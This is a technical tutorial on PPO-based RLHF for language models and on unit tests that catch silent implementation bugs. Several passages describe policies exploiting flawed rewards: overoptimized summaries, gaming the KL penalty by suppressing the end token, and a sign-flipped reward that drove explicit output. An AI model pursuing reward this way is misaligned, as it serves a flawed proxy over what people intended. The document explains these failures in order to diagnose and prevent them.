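# Debugging and testing PPO training of language models on human feedback

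## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from their choices to score any response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. For several years that algorithm was usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general method from 2017. OpenAI's InstructGPT (March 2022) set the three-step recipe that Interconnects' 2026 survey of training methods, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, takes as its starting point.

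PPO runs are hard to debug because many coding mistakes do not stop the program. The run finishes and its training curves look smooth, but the model is worse than it should be, or scores well for reasons nobody intended. The cause could be a bug, an unlucky choice of hyperparameters, inaccurate reward scores, or a limitation of training on human feedback. Telling these apart requires a fairly detailed understanding of the PPO calculation, since most of the useful tests check one particular quantity inside it.

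### The three stages

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a 2020 OpenAI experiment that trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Their numbers indicate the scale of a small project.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes a model that has already learned to predict general text and trains it further on examples that people wrote, still by predicting the next token. Huang and colleagues trained for one pass over 116,722 posts with human-written summaries. The resulting SFT model can already summarize, and the other models in the pipeline start as copies of it or of models trained from it.

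Next comes the reward model. This is the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a labeler preferred, and a response y⁻ that the labeler rejected. The loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity inside the logarithm is the model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would pick y⁺. If the preferred response scores one point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a preferred response that scores one point lower gives 1.31. Huang and colleagues went once through 92,858 such comparisons.

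This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score would not change it, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a reward of 3 in one project cannot be compared with a reward of 3 in another. Huang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores until the human-written summaries average zero. They use only the score at the special token that marks the end of a response. The model also produces numbers at other positions, but those outputs were never trained on the comparisons. A response that reaches the length limit without an end token has no meaningful score, so they give it a fixed score of −1.

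In the PPO stage, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and PPO updates the policy a few times on that batch. The program then discards the batch and samples a new one. Huang and colleagues sampled a million summaries in about 1,950 batches of 512, with four updates on each batch.

### Four models in memory

PPO needs four models at once. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO, used to measure how far the policy has moved. The reward model scores the policy's responses. The critic, also called the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.

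Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, started the policy and the reference model from the same seven-billion-parameter SFT model, and the critic from the reward model. Huang and colleagues did the same. Starting the critic from the reward model gives it sensible initial estimates, which improves the earliest policy updates. PPO changes only the policy and the critic, but the reference and reward models still take up memory. For their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues had to move them off the GPUs.

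Starting the policy and the reference model as copies of the same model also helps with testing. At the first step they must assign identical probabilities to every token, so any difference is an error.

### From one score to a reward for every token

PPO does not maximize the score alone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 on the modified reward that most later work adopted:

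R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × [ log π(y given x) − log π_ref(y given x) ]

Here π is the policy's probability for the whole response, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket's average over responses sampled from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the policy's output varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because they had asked labelers to judge only the style.

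The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty splits into one piece per token. Write dₜ for the log-probability of token t under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Then the reward at token t is

rₜ = −β × dₜ, with the score r(x, y) added at the last token.

A single dₜ is negative whenever the policy assigns a token a lower probability than the reference model does, and the "penalty" is then a small bonus. Such bonuses are normal for individual tokens, though newcomers who see them in a log may take them for a bug. The KL divergence itself can never be negative, so if the average dₜ over a large batch stays clearly below zero, something in the calculation is wrong.

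### The critic and the advantage

A single score at the end of a response doesn't show which tokens contributed to it, so PPO uses a critic to help assign credit to individual tokens. At each token, the critic uses the prompt and the response so far to predict Vₜ, the total reward from that token onward, including the KL terms. PPO then computes each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. A positive advantage makes the token more probable in that context, and a negative one makes it less probable.

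There is more than one way to estimate it. One could add up all the rewards from token t to the end and subtract Vₜ. That estimate does not lean on the critic's later predictions, but it is noisy, because everything that happened afterward by chance gets into it. Or one could look a single step ahead:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

The one-step estimate compares the prediction before the token with the token's own reward plus the prediction after it. After the last token, the prediction counts as zero. This estimate is much less noisy, but any error in the critic carries directly into it. γ is the discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less in other uses of reinforcement learning. Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language model training nearly always sets γ to 1 because the score applies to the response as a whole, and there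 is no good reason to give earlier tokens less weight.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two approaches:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

or, in the form that programs compute from the last token backward, Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step estimate remains, and at λ = 1 the critic's later predictions cancel out and leave the full sum of rewards minus Vₜ. Huang and colleagues used 0.95, which sits close to the full sum.

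The critic learns at the same time as the policy. Its loss is the average of (Vₜ − Gₜ)², where Gₜ is the sum of the actual rewards from token t onward. Huang and colleagues add this loss, weighted by 0.1, to the policy's loss and limit how much the critic's predictions can change on one batch.

### A worked example with three tokens

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's original code, contains a small example that is easy to follow by hand. The prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would", which GPT-2 splits into three tokens. Training has already raised the probability of "would" from about 2.1% under the reference model to 3.9% and lowered that of the comma from 3.6% to 2.6%. The score for the response is 0.4 and β is 0.15. The critic's values below are made up for illustration, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

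| Token | dₜ | Reward rₜ | Critic Vₜ | δₜ | Advantage Aₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.3315 | 0.0497 | 0.1 | 0.1497 | 0.2551 |
| he | −0.0426 | 0.0064 | 0.2 | 0.1064 | 0.1109 |
| would | 0.6351 | 0.3047 | 0.3 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |

Each reward starts as dₜ multiplied by −0.15 (the post's prose omits the minus sign). This gives the comma a bonus of 0.0497 and "would" a deduction of 0.0953. Adding the score of 0.4 brings the reward for "would" to 0.3047. As a check, the three rewards sum to 0.361, which equals the score minus 0.15 times the sum of the differences.

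PPO computes the advantages backward from the last token. For "would", the advantage is the reward of 0.3047 minus the prediction of 0.3, or 0.0047. For "he", the one-step term is 0.0064 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1064, and adding 0.95 times the advantage for "would" gives 0.1109. For the comma, the one-step term is 0.0497 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1497, and adding 0.95 times the advantage for "he" gives 0.2551.

The last token carries nearly all of the reward but gets almost none of the credit, because the critic had already predicted 0.3 by that point. The comma gets the most credit, mostly because the critic's opening prediction was only 0.1 and the response went on to earn 0.361. With other critic values, the same response and score would produce quite different updates, and the reward curve would not show the difference. The critic's loss here is the mean squared gap between its predictions and the actual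 sums of 0.361, 0.311 and 0.305, or about 0.027.

Implementations usually then subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation, which practitioners call whitening. Whitening these three tokens alone would turn their advantages into 1.28, −0.12 and −1.16, so PPO would now lower the probability of the token "would". In a real batch of 512 summaries, the mean comes from thousands of tokens, but the sign of a whitened advantage still depends on how the token did relative to the rest of the batch.

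### The clipped update

Sampling text is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first of them, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

ρₜ = π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

where π_old is the policy as it stood when it sampled the batch. It is easy to mix up π_old with the reference model. The program replaces π_old with every new batch, while the reference model stays the same for the whole run. In code, ρₜ is the exponential of the difference between two log-probabilities, and at the first update on a batch it equals exactly 1.

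PPO then maximizes the average over all tokens of

min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) × Aₜ )

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 1−ε or above 1+ε by the nearest of those limits. A common value of ε, and the one Huang and colleagues used, is 0.2.

The comma in the example has an unwhitened advantage of 0.2551. If an update raises its log-probability by 0.25, its ratio becomes 1.284. The unclipped product is then 0.328 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 0.2551 = 0.306, so the minimum is 0.306. This value doesn't depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero and the comma contributes nothing further to the policy's update on this batch. If the update instead lowers the log-probability by 0.25, the ratio is 0.779 and the minimum is the unclipped product, 0.199, whose gradient pushes the probability back up. When the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls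 below 0.8. As Lambert explains case by case, clipping removes a token's gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

Even with clipping, a token's probability ratio can go well past 1.2, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can change it too. Clipping also limits movement only within a single batch. Over two thousand batches, small permitted steps can take the model any distance from where it started, and the KL penalty counteracts this slower drift.

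### GRPO, a relative without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards). GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recent research favors GRPO and other critic-free methods over PPO. Six of the nine training libraries compared in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) still offered PPO. The most downloaded of the nine is Hugging Face's own *TRL*, whose documentation marks its PPO trainer as experimental and its GRPO trainer as stable.

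GRPO results about ratios, clipping or the sampling of responses have a fair chance of carrying over to PPO, because both algorithms do these things in nearly the same way. Results about advantages carry over less well, and GRPO experiments can't help with critic errors because GRPO has no critic. The source of the reward often differs too, since much GRPO work is on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no learned reward model is used.

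### Why errors stay hidden

Unlike an ordinary supervised run, PPO has neither a fixed dataset nor a loss that roughly measures what the designer cares about. In a supervised run, the designer cares how well the model predicts examples it has not seen, and the loss approximates this, so a loss that does not fall is a warning.

The policy produces its own training data, so a fault in one update changes the responses in the next batch, which in turn affect the rewards, the critic's targets and the following update. The Hugging Face post documents an example. Adam, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, contains a tiny constant for numerical safety, and the software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow apply it at slightly different points in the formula. With the constant set to the same value, PyTorch takes larger steps early in training. After two epochs, the largest probability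 ratio was 1.81 in PyTorch, against 1.23 in OpenAI's original TensorFlow code, and clipping occurred 4.4 times as often. A policy that has moved further also receives a larger KL penalty on the next batch, so the gap can compound. The two versions performed about equally well in the end on the small GPT-2 model, so a test of its final reward would have missed the problem. It appeared only on the larger GPT-2 XL, where the KL divergence and the scores spiked.

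The reward comes from a trained model, and it is often wrong. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, which agreed with the human choice on 63%, 67% and 69% of held-out comparisons. Some of the disagreement arises because people also disagree with each other. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on the best of four responses only about 60% of the time. Other errors are systematic. In the cases where Zheng and colleagues' reward models differed most from the labelers, the Chinese model had given higher scores to longer answers with invented facts, and the English model had preferred a confident, inaccurate answer about an Iraqi pastry to a reply that asked for more information. Reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons can also lead to different PPO results. One of Zheng and colleagues' models was about as accurate after 200 training steps as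 after a full pass through the data, yet PPO that started from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results.

A wrong score does more damage in PPO than a wrong label does in supervised training, because PPO trains the policy toward high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the updates make that kind more frequent. Ziegler and colleagues also pointed out that the reward model learned from the starting model's text but has to score text from a policy that keeps moving away from it.

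The loss does not measure how well the policy performs. At the first update on any batch, every ratio is 1, so PPO's objective equals the average advantage, which whitening has just set to zero. The policy loss is therefore zero at that point, however good the policy is. The policy learns from the gradient, which a loss curve doesn't show. The critic's loss does measure prediction error, but it falls just as readily when the critic learns to predict the rewards of a bad policy.

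When Zheng and colleagues ran plain PPO, the training loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the responses any better. They concluded that neither curve indicates whether PPO "is optimizing correctly". Their result shows that a run can fail even when its curves look good. It comes from one setup with one family of reward models, so it does not show that the curves are worthless, and a reward that never rises is still a bad sign. In March 2026 the developers of TRL wrote that training was "still too often driven by vibes", with people convincing themselves that a run is working because the curves move the right way and they like a few samples.

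### Four kinds of fault

When a run goes wrong, the cause may be the code, the settings, the reward or data, or the method. The most practical way to tell these apart is to ask what would fix the run.

A coding error makes the program compute something other than the formulas above. For example, if dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, stays on during PPO, the same token gets a different probability each time the program evaluates it. The ratio is then not 1 at the first update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Another error is using the same special token to end responses and to pad short ones. The training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the endings, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues warn against this and note that it is common.

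A poor setting is a number, such as the learning rate, β or the batch size, that does not suit the task in an otherwise correct program. Changing the number fixes the problem. The distinction between poor settings and coding errors is not sharp. For example, both versions of Adam work as documented, and a person who copies a published value from one library to the other has made no programming mistake in the usual sense.

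When the reward or dataset is faulty, PPO itself may be working as designed. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with their smallest model, which had one billion parameters, reached a higher total reward than the others, even with the KL penalty included. But GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the samples contained long strings of words with no spaces between them. This is a case of overoptimization, which is training past the point where more reward means better text. The reward model of that size had agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the two larger ones had agreed on 73% and 77%, so it is the first thing to suspect. However, a larger β might also have kept the policy from producing such text, and when either of two changes could fix a failure, it is somewhat arbitrary which problem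 to call the cause.

A problem is a limit of the method if it remains when the code is correct, the settings are reasonable, and the reward and data are as good as anyone can make them. This is much the hardest of the four to establish. Ziegler and colleagues found a possible example in their summarization experiments. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Since the same people's judgments had trained the reward model, their high ratings showed that the training had fitted those judgments, but not that the judgments captured what the researchers cared about. Correcting the PPO code would not help. Better instructions might, since nobody had told the labelers to mark copying down, and in that case the fault would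 lie in the data. If careful labelers with good instructions still rewarded the wrong thing, the problem would be a limit of learning from human ratings, and it would affect GRPO or any other algorithm trained on the same ratings as much as PPO.

We can't attribute a result to PPO itself until we have ruled out the code, the settings and the reward as causes. The code is the easiest of these to check, because we can work out the correct values of many quantities in the PPO calculation before the run begins.

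## Unit tests: quantities whose correct value is known in advance

A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an answer worked out beforehand. In PPO, the output might be a log-probability, an advantage or a gradient whose correct value we know without training anything. Most of these tests take seconds on a small model, and a failure points to the faulty part.

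Every test needs a tolerance, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, two correct ways of computing a log-probability usually agree to within about 0.00001. To save memory, training programs often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, as Huang and colleagues did in their 2024 summarization study. In the 2023 Hugging Face post by Huang and colleagues, GPT-2 gives two tokens logits (the raw numbers that a language model converts into probabilities) of −111.30 and −110.94. Bfloat16 rounds these to −111.5 and −111, so the gap between them grows from 0.36 to 0.5. It is best to run each test first in 32-bit arithmetic with a tight tolerance, then in the training precision with a looser one.

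### Before the first update

The policy and the reference model start as identical copies, so the first test compares them. It samples a batch of responses, records each token's log-probability, and recomputes the log-probabilities under both models just before the first update. Every probability ratio should be 1 and every difference dₜ should be 0. In the three-token example, both models give log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690, so the KL penalty is zero and the only reward is the score on the last token. The test should check the largest deviation in the batch, with a tolerance of about 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic, because positive and negative errors in dₜ can cancel in an average.

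Dropout left on by mistake is a common reason for failure. Dropout is active in a PyTorch model's training mode and inactive in its evaluation mode. Some programs switch to training mode just before the update, so the test has to run in the same mode as the update. Deliberately turning dropout on once is a useful way to confirm that the test then fails.

A bug can also make this test pass. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from his course on RLHF, lists one in which the program uses the log-probabilities stored at sampling time as the current ones. Both halves of the ratio then come from the same stored values, so it stays near 1 throughout training and clipping never happens. A second test can catch this by making one update with a fairly large learning rate, recomputing the ratios and checking that some of them have changed. If the program makes only one update on each batch, however, ratios of exactly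 1 are correct throughout training, because the policy has not yet changed when the loss is computed. Lambert says to expect a clipping rate of zero in that case.

### Log-probabilities on a known text

Comparing the policy with its own copy can't reveal a mistake that affects both in the same way. A language model's output at position t is its prediction for token t+1, so the program has to shift the outputs by one place before it looks up each token's probability. If it skips the shift, it gets the same wrong probabilities for the policy and the reference model, and every ratio is still 1.

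The remedy is to use a text with published log-probabilities. Given the public GPT-2 weights, the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would", the program should return the three values above to within 0.0001. A made-up input can test whether the program handles very small probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 0 and −200, the second has a log-probability of −200. A program that computes the probability and then takes its logarithm returns minus infinity, because e⁻²⁰⁰ rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Lambert recommends the combined log-softmax function, which avoids this error.

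The comparison of copies also misses errors in handling temperature. Samplers often divide the logits by a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier. The training code has to divide by the same number, or it computes probabilities for a distribution that did not produce the responses. Suppose two tokens have logits of 1.0986 (the logarithm of 3) and 0. At temperature 1, the first token has a probability of 0.75 and a log-probability of −0.2877. At 0.7, the setting in both of Huang and colleagues' projects, these become 0.828 and −0.1891. A tolerance of 0.0001 is ample for a test of these log-probabilities. In an informal trial without the division, Huang and colleagues saw the KL rise faster than expected and performance get worse.

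Ziegler and colleagues instead divided the starting model's logits by the temperature once, at the start, so that sampling and training could both run at temperature 1. An implementation that does this and also passes 0.7 to the sampler applies the temperature twice, and the sampler's log-probability in the test is then −0.1010.

A separate test should check that padding does not change the log-probabilities of the real text. The prompts in a batch differ in length, so the program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, typically on the left so that the response directly follows the prompt. An attention mask must hide these tokens from the model, and the position numbers must skip them. If two padding tokens precede "usually", that word should still have position 0, and the three response tokens should have positions 1, 2 and 3.

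A unit test for padding can compute the log-probabilities of one text without padding, with padding on the left and with padding on the right, and check that they agree. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison between OpenAI's code, which put the padding between the prompt and the response, and a rebuilt version, which put it on the left. The logits agreed to about three decimal places.

Outputs from large models running in low precision will not agree this closely. When Huang and colleagues moved the padding to the other side, the average score from their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model changed by 0.0005, which is negligible compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 1.9. Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the test should also report the largest change in any single score. A change of 0.1 would be worth investigating.

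Supplying position numbers in the wrong place can also cause trouble. The Hugging Face generation function already adjusted them for padding, and according to a comment in the 2023 code, generation collapsed when the programmers also passed in their own. A good check is to generate a response from the same prompt with and without padding, always choosing the most likely token. The two responses should be identical in 32-bit arithmetic.

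### Endings, scores and masks

A loss mask marks which tokens to train on, with a 1 for every response token and a 0 for the prompt and padding. For the response ", he would", followed by an end token and two padding tokens, the response part of the mask should be 1 1 1 1 0 0, and the test should require an exact match. GPT-2 has no official padding token, and if the program reuses the end token for padding, the real end token gets masked too, giving 1 1 1 0 0 0. Lambert accepts masks that leave out the end token, provided the program does so consistently. Including it seems safer, because PPO also has to train the model's choice of when to stop.

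A second, more general mask test is to put a huge number, such as 1,000,000, into the advantages and critic predictions at every masked position and check that the loss and its gradient stay exactly the same. This catches programs that train on prompt tokens or padding, both of which are on Lambert's list of silent bugs. The number has to be finite. Using NaN would make correct code fail, because programs often apply a mask by multiplying by zero, and zero times NaN is still NaN.

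Another test checks that the program reads the score at the end token. For one summary in Huang and colleagues' paper, the reward model outputs −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark after it, and 0.65 at the end token. A program that reads one token too early would log 0.24, and nobody would notice. The test replaces the reward model with a stand-in that returns each token's position as its score. The score the program reads should then equal the position of the end token exactly.

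The test batch should contain prompts of different lengths. Huang and colleagues find the end token by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. If a program searches the whole sequence this way and the prompt has padding on the left, it finds padding at position 0 and steps back to −1. Python treats index −1 as the last element, so the program returns the score from the wrong place without raising an error.

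The program must then add the score to the reward of the last generated token. Lambert warns against writing it into the last column of the array instead, because in a short response that column is padding. Depending on the program, the mask may remove the score, or the backward sum that computes advantages may carry only part of it back to the real tokens. With 20 padding tokens and λ = 0.95, the score would reach the last real token with a weight of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The test sets β to 0 and checks that each response's only nonzero reward is at its last real token and equals its score.

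A test of the fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses can use a stand-in reward model that always returns 2 and three responses: one that ends early, one whose end token is in the last permitted position, and one that never ends. The scores should be 2, 2 and −1. A program that detects endings by the padding after them would wrongly give the second response −1, because no padding follows its end token. Some libraries may use a different rule. The example command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation sets "missing_eos_penalty" to 1.0. If a library subtracts this penalty instead of replacing the score, the third score should be 1.

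The test confirms that the program assigns −1 to an unfinished summary, but whether −1 is a low score depends on the reward model. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to a finished summary by the supervised model, so an unfinished one would have scored higher on that prompt. This problem did no lasting harm in their runs, where the trained models learned to end their summaries.

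### Averages over tokens and batches

A batch is often too large for the GPU's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and makes one update. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same gradient as processing the whole batch at once.

Lambert gives a small example of how averaging token losses can go wrong. A response of five tokens has losses of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, and a response of ten tokens has nine losses of 1 and one of 10. Averaging over all fifteen tokens gives 33/15 = 2.2. Averaging within each response first gives 2.8 and 1.9, and the mean of those is 2.35. Dividing each response's total by a fixed maximum length of ten, then averaging the two results, gives 1.65.

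Suppose the program is meant to average over all tokens, but each response is its own micro-batch. If the code averages within each micro-batch and then takes the mean of those averages, it returns 2.35 instead of the full batch's 2.2. Accumulation then changes the training objective, because a token of the short response counts twice as much as a token of the long one. The code should instead divide each micro-batch's sum by the number of tokens in the full batch. The test needs responses of unequal length, since equal lengths would hide the error.

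The comparison should cover the gradients as well as the loss, with a relative tolerance of about 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic. Comparing the weights after an Adam update is less informative, because Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a gradient that is twice too large everywhere produces almost the same step.

The result of whitening depends on whether the variance of n numbers is computed by dividing by n or by n − 1. The nine numbers 1.2, 1.3, ..., 2.0 have a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.0667 if we divide by nine, or 0.0750 if we divide by eight. Whitening therefore turns 1.2 into −1.549 in the first case and −1.461 in the second. Huang and colleagues found that TensorFlow divided by n and PyTorch, by default, by n − 1. Both conventions are legitimate, so the test has to specify which one the program should follow. A tolerance of 0.001 is tight enough to distinguish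 them.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation hardly matters in a PPO batch with thousands of tokens. It matters more in GRPO, where the standard deviation may come from a handful of responses. Lambert's GRPO formula divides by the group size, while the code in the same lecture calls a PyTorch function that divides by one less. For a group of four, the code's advantages are 13% smaller than the formula's. GRPO also needs a test in which all responses in a group get the same reward. The standard deviation is then zero, and the advantages should be 0 rather than NaN.

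Whatever the convention, whitened advantages should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. PyTorch's rsqrt function returns one over the square root, so the code is right to multiply by it. A reader commenting on the 2023 post suggested dividing instead, but that would give the nine numbers a standard deviation of 0.067, an error that a check on the standard deviation would catch.

A program can also include padding in the averages by mistake. In the three-token example, whitening gives the token "he" an advantage of −0.12. Including three padding positions with advantages of zero halves the mean, and "he" gets +0.52 instead. PPO would then raise the token's probability when it should lower it.

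### Clipping

Four cases cover PPO's clipped objective for one token when ε is 0.2. The last column shows the gradient with respect to the token's log-probability, and a positive number means the update makes the token more probable.

| Ratio ρ | Advantage A | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |

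At a ratio of 1.3, the gradient is zero if the advantage is positive and nonzero if it is negative. For the first row, the test can use any current log-probability and subtract 0.2624, the logarithm of 1.3, to get the old one. A tolerance of 0.0001 is fine for the objective, but the gradients expected to be zero should match exactly. The test should avoid ratios of exactly 0.8 and 1.2, where the slope changes abruptly.

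The usual mistake is a sign error. Optimizers minimize, so programs negate the objective, and the smaller of the two terms becomes the larger of the two losses. If a programmer negates the terms but still takes the smaller one, the gradient vanishes in the two cases where it should remain, and vice versa. No test at the first update catches this mistake, because all ratios are then 1.

The critic often has a similar limit. In Lambert's version, the loss is half the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the new prediction clipped to within ε of the old one. With ε = 0.2, an old prediction of 0.1, a new one of 0.35 and a target of 0.361, the clipped prediction is 0.3, so the loss should be 0.00186 and its gradient zero.

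The program should also treat advantages as constants when it computes the policy's gradient. If the critic is a separate network, we can test this by computing gradients from the policy loss alone and checking that the critic's gradients are exactly zero.

### Negative KL, by chance and by mistake

The true KL is never negative, but a program has to estimate it from the responses it happened to sample, and the estimate can be. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives each 0.5. Then dₜ is 0.182 for the first token and −0.223 for the second, and the true KL is

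0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020

Four samples in ten have a negative dₜ. The average over 100 samples is negative about one time in six, but the average over 10,000 is practically never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes this simple estimate as unbiased but very noisy, and notes that it can be negative.

The tolerance for this test should be statistical. We can sum dₜ within each response, average these totals over the batch, and estimate the standard error of that average from how much the totals vary. An average more than three standard errors below zero needs an explanation. Treating each token as an independent sample would make the standard error too small, because tokens in the same response depend on one another.

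If the KL stays negative, the responses probably don't come from the distribution whose probabilities the program is computing. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.8, the policy gives it 0.6, and the sampler always takes the most likely token. Every sample then has dₜ = −0.288, however large the batch, although the true KL is +0.105. Top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens, can have the same effect. *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, quotes TRL's explanation that the policy can spread out its probabilities until the top tokens are less likely than under the reference model, while the sampler still picks them.

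A negative KL distorts training as well as measurement. The KL penalty is part of the reward, so a negative value becomes a bonus, and PPO will train the policy to get more of it. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes how a minimum response length can cause this. The sampler blocks the end token until the response is long enough, so the policy can give that token a tiny probability and all others a high one without losing reward. The FAQ adds that this is often easier than learning to score well with the reward model. It recommends plain sampling, with no minimum length and no top-k or top-p limit.

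In a user's log from the forum post *Unstable PPO training*, TRL reported a KL of −5,529.82 and an average probability ratio of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, and skipped the batch because the ratio was above its threshold of 10. With β at 0.05, as in the 2024 summarization study, that KL would add 276 points to the reward. TRL's warning listed incorrect generation settings as a possible cause, but the log alone isn't enough to determine what went wrong.

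### Choosing a KL estimate

Switching to an estimate that can't be negative would get rid of negative values, but it may not be a good fix. *MDPO* (2025) lists three estimates that go back to a 2020 note by John Schulman, and the two-token example is small enough to compute each one's effect exactly. In the table, "slope" means how fast the penalty grows as the first token's logit increases. The true KL is 0.0201 and its slope is 0.0973.

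| Estimate for one token | Average value | Slope if the estimate is in the reward | Slope if it is in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = dₜ | 0.0201 | 0.0973 | 0 |
| k2 = dₜ² / 2 | 0.0199 | −0.0020 | 0.0973 |
| k3 = exp(−dₜ) − 1 + dₜ | 0.0201 | −0.0027 | 0.1000 |

PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, where only k1 has the correct slope. With k3, the logged KL would look normal, but the penalty would have almost no effect, and that small effect would be in the wrong direction. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss, where k1 has no effect on average, k2 is correct and k3 is close. A unit test can check these slopes to within 0.0001 by weighting each of the two tokens by its exact probability instead of sampling.

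*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds more generally that k3 gives biased gradients in both places. In an experiment in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the measured KL fell far below zero and the gradients kept growing with k1 in the loss, while k2 stayed stable. The experiment used a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens in stages instead of writing from left to right. The details may differ for other models, but the zero in the table doesn't depend on how a model generates text. The choice between k2 and k3 may matter less in practice, since *MDPO*, which also trained diffusion models, found little difference between them.

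Another drawback of k3 for monitoring is that it is valid only for tokens sampled from the policy being scored, as PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains. For other tokens, it stays positive but no longer measures the KL. A wrong sampling setting that would make k1 negative would therefore not be obvious from k3, so it makes sense to log both.

### Advantages and the sign of the penalty

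The three-token example can test the whole path from the score to the advantages, which should be 0.2551, 0.1109 and 0.0047.

If the program adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, the advantages are 0.3154, 0.2791 and 0.1953. These look just as plausible as the correct values because they are still positive and still fall from the first token to the last. But after whitening, the advantage of "he" is +0.31 instead of −0.12, so the update pushes its probability up instead of down. This is an easy mistake to make. The worked example in Huang and colleagues' 2023 post shows the reward with a plus sign, although the surrounding text describes a penalty.

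The tolerance should be about 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.01 would miss a program that ignores λ and uses 1, because the first advantage would be 0.2609 instead of 0.2551. The test can also add two padding positions after the response, with critic predictions of 1,000. The three advantages should not change. If they do, the program is counting reward from beyond the end of the response.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, with people rating its output during the run, when a code refactor flipped the sign of the reward and ruined the run. They write that this would normally produce incoherent text. For example, negating the whole of r − β × KL rewards the policy for moving away from normal language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Although they do not print the code, the outcome fits a program that was maximizing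 −r − β × KL, where the penalty still kept the text fluent while the policy learned to produce whatever people rated lowest.

The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, similar to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

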